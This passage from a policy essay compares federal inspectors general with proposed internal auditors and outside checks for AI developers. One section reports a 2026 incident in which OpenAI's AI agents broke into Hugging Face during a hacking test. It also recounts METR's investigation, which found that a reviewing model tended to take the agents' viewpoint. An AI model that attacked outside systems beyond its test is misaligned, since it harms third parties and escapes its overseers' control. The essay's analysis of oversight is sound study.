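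VA OIG took precautions that it had found missing in the department, including evaluated prompts. But it also decided that its own use of AI was not high-impact, reasoning that its teams do not base decisions mainly on AI. When an agency makes that kind of judgment about itself, its IG can question it, but no IG oversees VA OIG. Other IG offices could question the judgment in their regular reviews of one another if CIGIE's standards covered the use of AI.

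Checking a summary against its source is a good way to catch fabrications, but it is less reliable for omissions because the inspector has to notice that something is absent. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, omissions were more common than fabrications. An inspector who relies on a summary of a long interview could miss the one remark that mattered. Offices that have lost a fifth of their staff will still be tempted by the time saved. If an IG's chatbot runs on the agency's systems, the IG also needs assurance that agency managers cannot read what witnesses said in confidence.

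### The Pentagon's office for responsible AI

The Defense Department also has a body inside management to keep its AI safe, the Responsible AI Division. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Pentagon, reports that officials described the division's task as speeding up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and streamlining policy barriers. Such a division can get involved while engineers are still designing a system, which an IG generally should not do. But it promotes the technology it is supposed to check, a conflict of interest similar to the one that led Congress to create IGs.

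The Pentagon office that oversees AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts for that work by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The department then had 378 reported uses of AI. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025 because officials had other priorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) review. Officials in four parts of the department said that during that time they had problems colleagues elsewhere could have helped with. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. In four cases, respondents said none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight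 Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

IG offices have also lost many people, so the vacancies alone do not prove that a management office is the weaker design. But the law gives an IG a way to tell Congress that its budget is too small. The Responsible AI Division has no equivalent, and its staffing became public because a Senate committee asked in 2024 for a GAO review. The CDAO itself has also moved down the hierarchy, and since August 2025 it has reported to an under secretary instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary.

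The department's IG had also examined the CDAO and found in November 2024 that it was behind schedule on part of its work (DoD OIG 2024). Two months later President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the IG who had announced the findings.

### Proposals for AI watchdogs in government

Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes on AI governance, has proposed a special IG for a government-run project to build human-level AI. A special IG would suit a project that draws on several departments. She doubts that existing IG offices have the necessary expertise, and the 2026 audits provide some evidence for this. A new office could hire AI researchers from the start, though it would have to compete with AI companies for them.

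*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a 2026 paper, instead proposes pairing audit units inside agencies with the existing IGs and GAO. This is a sensible division of work, because a unit close to the engineers could test models while the IG checked whether the unit tested honestly and GAO compared agencies from outside. But the unit could end up like the Pentagon's division, short of staff and answerable to people who want to move quickly. If it did no tests, the IG would again be left to report missing documents.

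Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, had less confidence in IGs in 2026. It preferred to log how officials use AI, have software flag problems and strengthen GAO. Logs would show which records a chatbot helped to write at VA, where nobody can tell now. GAO is also harder for a president to control, because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. But GAO, like an IG, cannot order an agency to act. In its October review, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the Defense Department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI, which suggests that the department had been slow to do so.

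### A secret defense project

Suppose the Defense Department is building a powerful AI system in secret, and an engineer believes that managers have skipped safety tests. GAO notes that the department is exempt from the AI inventory requirement, and the department would be unlikely to list a secret project anyway. The engineer complains to the department's IG, who opens an investigation. The Secretary of Defense then stops the investigation on national security grounds.

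When the Secretary uses this power to stop an investigation, the IG Act gives the IG 30 days to inform the armed services and oversight committees of both houses. The Secretary then has another 30 days to give them reasons. So a few members of Congress would learn that an investigation had existed and that the Secretary had ended it. They might learn very little about the missing tests, because the IG would not have finished investigating. An IG who tried a seven-day letter instead would have to send it through the same Secretary.

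The committees could question the Secretary in a closed hearing, hold back money or ask GAO to investigate. Any of these could work, but each needs members who are willing to press the matter and able to judge a technical dispute in which the department holds all the evidence. The Secretary may also have a legitimate reason for refusing, because an investigation gives more people access to sensitive details that a foreign government would want.

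A special IG would change the outcome only if Congress wrote the law carefully, for example by leaving out the Secretary's power to stop an investigation or by requiring the President to approve each use of that power personally. Congress would first have to know about the project, so this remedy fits a program whose existence is public but whose details are secret. An internal audit unit might have known about the skipped tests before the engineer complained, but the Secretary could also order that unit to stop its work.

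If the system automatically logged each test that managers ran, the evidence would survive after the Secretary ended the investigation, provided that nobody in the department could alter the log. If the software also warned cleared staff at GAO or a congressional committee whenever a required test was missing, the Secretary could not hide the problem just by stopping the IG. The department would object that this creates another store of secrets to protect. Congress would also have to require the arrangement before the project began.

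## Could an AI company have an inspector general?

Few writers have proposed an inspector general for an AI company under that name. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on European AI institutions, cites US IGs as a related model for a European investigator who would check whether companies and governments follow AI standards. That investigator would work outside the companies, and the special IG that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed would oversee a government project. The most developed proposals for a watchdog inside a company resemble an IG but borrow from corporate internal audit or from independent federal agencies such as the Federal Reserve.

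### Internal audit and protected safety teams

An internal audit function is a team inside a company that checks its risk management and reports to the board of directors instead of senior management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should have one. Usually, the people who build a product are responsible for its risks, risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

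Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and take complaints from whistleblowers. Studies of other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is only suggestive, because well-run companies may be more likely to invest in auditors.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what such a team would do. Its auditors could look at three things:

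- **The model:** whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves, and whether its filters block harmful output.
- **The systems around it:** access controls, monitoring, incident response, and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it.
- **The company's decisions:** who can approve a release or override a safety objection, and whether warnings reach the board.

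Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and the results go out of date fastest. Auditing decisions is cheapest, and the results stay current longest. The paper estimates that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an auditor who tested models once a year would be about three releases behind. It suggests different schedules for different subjects, from annual reviews to continuous monitoring.

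They see advantages in having a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Auditors could need organization charts, incident records, staff interviews, logs or code. More technical access improves an audit but creates more ways for secrets to leak.

In a Lawfare article, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) looked instead at the staff who do the safety work. At OpenAI, a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board. The board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive, therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell it when restraint was needed.

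Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments to both teams, that members be protected from removal, and that the company set aside funding for the teams that does not depend on its growth. These protections are close to an IG's and would make it easier for a safety team to resist pressure. But unlike an IG, the Preparedness Team does the work that needs checking, so the company would still need someone else to check it.

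### What developers have now

AI companies commit to little of this in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those policies. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, each scored 90 percent for a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and no other company scored above 25 percent. Microsoft had the highest score for committing to independent internal audit, at 50 percent. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25 percent for vaguer commitments to independent review. The scores measure only written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they have written.

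Many developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires them to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is adequately managing its most serious risks. An internal audit team could do this, but the code lets each company choose who does.

Companies do invite outsiders to test their models, but they largely set the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that extensive use of non-public information is standard in audits in older industries but missing from even the best of these assessments. When METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

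### The IG's features in a company

Most features of the office have a plausible corporate version, though each has a weak point.

| Feature | Federal IG | Possible version in a company | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President with Senate consent, or the head of the body | Independent directors choose the auditor | The chief executive may have picked the directors |
| Removal | President or agency head, who must give Congress notice and reasons | Independent directors vote, and send their reasons to a regulator | The company can pay the auditor to leave |
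| Access | Legal right to the agency's records, and subpoenas for outsiders | Standing right to records, staff, systems and unreleased models | Managers control the systems, and the auditor has no subpoena |
| Budget | Congress sees the IG's own request | The board sets aside several years' money, including computing time | Costs may rise faster than the fund |
| Staff | The IG hires without agency approval | The auditor hires, and pays staff in cash instead of company shares | Research teams can offer far more |
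| Complaints | Employees complain in confidence | Employees complain directly to the auditor, with protection from retaliation | Managers can guess who complained in a small team |
| Publication | Most reports go online within three days | The auditor publishes summaries and describes any cuts | Reports may expose secrets or invite lawsuits |
| Second body | Congress | The board, a regulator or the public | None combines Congress's independence with its control of money |

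A company could adopt the first six rows with little more than its board's support. It could improve on the IG Act's access rules by giving auditors their own login to its records, so they would not have to ask for each document. The row on shares matters more at an AI company than at a government agency, because employees who own stock may lose a good deal of money if an audit delays a release.

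### A company has no Congress

Dual reporting is the hardest feature to copy, because a company has an obvious counterpart to the agency head, the chief executive, but none to Congress.

The usual proposal is for a company's inspector general to report to the board, which has more formal power over managers than Congress has over federal agencies. The board can order managers to delay a release, and it can dismiss the chief executive the same day. But directors owe their duties to the company, and they may lose a confrontation even when they have the legal power to win it. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An inspector general who reported only to that board would have lost most of the people overseeing their work.

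A regulator could fine the company or block a release, depending on the law, and could read secrets the company would not publish. The United States does not yet have a federal AI regulator with these powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would create one in the Commerce Department. The regulator would need enough staff to act on the information it received. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about CAISI, the government's existing AI testing center, whose capacity would limit any requirement that it assess models before release. The regulator would also be part of the executive branch, under a president who might want the company to succeed.

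An industry body could receive the reports instead. Google has proposed one modeled on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the proposal does not specify who would pay for the body or whether it would have a guaranteed right to examine models.

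The public can't order a company to act on an inspector general's published report, but customers can leave, investors can ask questions and legislators can hold hearings. Publication is also hard to undo. But a report with enough detail about weak security to be useful might also help an attacker, and a summary that leaves out that detail might be too vague for anyone to act on.

A workable arrangement would probably use all three. The auditor would report a serious problem to the board in a version of the seven-day letter, which the board would have to pass on to a regulator. The public would get a summary, and a yearly statement from the auditor on whether managers had given full access. That statement would reveal no trade secrets, and the public would easily understand what it meant if the auditor refused to sign it.

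### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI let two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to compare them with an inspector general's powers.

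OpenAI granted the access voluntarily on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack ended. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior, including one that OpenAI added, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. They also could not ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behavior had arisen in training.

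They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made unavailable to its own researchers too. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

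OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and selected about 285 records. It supplied a much larger set for the third visit, after the investigators had written about the gaps. They say the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. The report would have been weaker under the original terms, and it improved only because OpenAI was willing to extend them.

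The investigators' 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without acknowledgment, and they wrote that it had not.

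Wijk and colleagues knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An IG would not face this particular pressure because it does not need an invitation.

A standing office with a right of access could have started investigating earlier. OpenAI opened a security investigation on July 5, after agents' activity caused an outage, and paused some tests. On July 7 it approved a restart, and the tests that followed led to the attack. An auditor already inside the company could have asked who approved the restart and on what evidence. That might not have prevented the attack, since an auditor with an inspector general's powers could only have recommended a longer pause. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent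 root cause investigations* reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. A second group looking at the records might have shortened that delay.

The office could also have chosen its own questions, including the safeguard questions that OpenAI excluded. It could have examined incidents that never affected another company. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents hit Hugging Face.

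The records were so long that even a standing office would have needed AI to get through them. The investigators relied heavily on AI, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. An office with months to spend could have checked more by hand and tried other developers' models.

An ordinary internal audit team would have reported to the board in confidence. The board might have learned much more than METR did, but the public might have learned less. An inspector's right of access is of little use to outsiders unless the inspector also has some right to publish.

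### Can a company bind itself?

A company can still promise, in its charter or in a contract, to dismiss its auditor only for cause, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* applies only to the executive branch. Caputo's proposal could therefore survive at a company, even though the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies Caputo took as a model, has lost this protection.

How reliable the promise is depends on who can change it. Directors can usually reverse a board policy at their next meeting. A published safety policy is no harder to change. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California's frontier AI law lets a company drop a safety commitment simply by publishing a new policy.

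A charter is harder to change, because in most US companies the directors must propose an amendment and the shareholders must approve it. But a founder or a few investors who hold most of the votes can remove the protection, and they may be the people the auditor annoys. Requiring a very large majority for amendments would help, although shareholders as a group still profit from a quick release.

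An employment contract would not reliably keep an inspector general in the job, because courts usually award dismissed employees money and rarely force employers to take them back. The IGs who sued in 2025 have so far ended up in much the same position. A large AI company could easily afford to pay such an award.

The promise is strong only if someone outside the company must agree to any change. For example, an independent trust could hold a special share that lets it veto the auditor's dismissal and any change to the auditor's powers. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and which was due to gain influence over time. It could hold such a veto, if shareholders could not rewrite the trust's own powers. A government customer or an insurer could also make its contract depend on the auditor's continued access.

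### Objections and replies

Even a well-protected auditor may come to see things as the company does. Schuett accepts that senior managers can capture an internal audit team, and the worry persists at IG offices despite their legal independence. Outside specialists, staff rotation and pay that doesn't depend on the share price would all help. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants independent evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, with a direct channel to government. Leicht expects them to be more willing to confront a company once it can no longer keep them out, but calls social capture an open problem.

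Expertise is a harder constraint, because most people who can judge frontier models work for the companies that build them. An office could begin with security controls and release decisions, which auditors from other industries know how to examine. If it examined only those, it would leave the same gap as the IGs' 2026 audits of federal AI, which mostly checked paperwork. The office would need at least a few people who can rerun a safety test and notice when it measures the wrong thing.

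The need to protect trade secrets favors an internal office, since an employee who works on the company's premises takes less information outside than a visiting auditor does. Gomez and colleagues describe further precautions, such as secure rooms and time limits on access. The office could also publish its reports with some material removed. METR (2025) read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and judged that Anthropic's cuts to the public version were justified on balance. Readers could then rely on METR's judgment of the cuts instead of Anthropic's.

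The last worry is that a weak audit may be worse than none if it makes people feel safe. In a comment on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that OpenAI got the publicity benefits of an independent investigation without real independence. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. Others replied that a limited investigation was much better than the company's account alone. Both points are reasonable, and the risk of false reassurance depends largely on whether the auditor states clearly what the company put off limits. METR did so, but news reports and company statements can easily omit those limits.

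### Outside checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Lawmakers are considering several kinds of outside checks.

One proposal would have governments license private organizations to verify companies' safety. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire such organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot program that may approve up to five of them. The main defect, identified in LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier. LawAI would require liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk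 would lose its own money.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Federal action may come sooner, as the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Either requirement would bring in an outside auditor, but an auditor who comes once a year depends on the company's staff to know which records exist.

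The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to an IG because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the government could also impose civil penalties and use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Those powers go well beyond an IG's. The evaluators would not depend on the company for their jobs, though they would depend on an agency under the President.

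Leicht thinks government staff inside private companies would be too intrusive and prefers independent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a case for government assessors, who could be faster and more independent than a new private industry when there are only about five companies to assess. Resident evaluators could also work alongside a company's own auditor, who would know where to look and could report findings to evaluators the company doesn't control.
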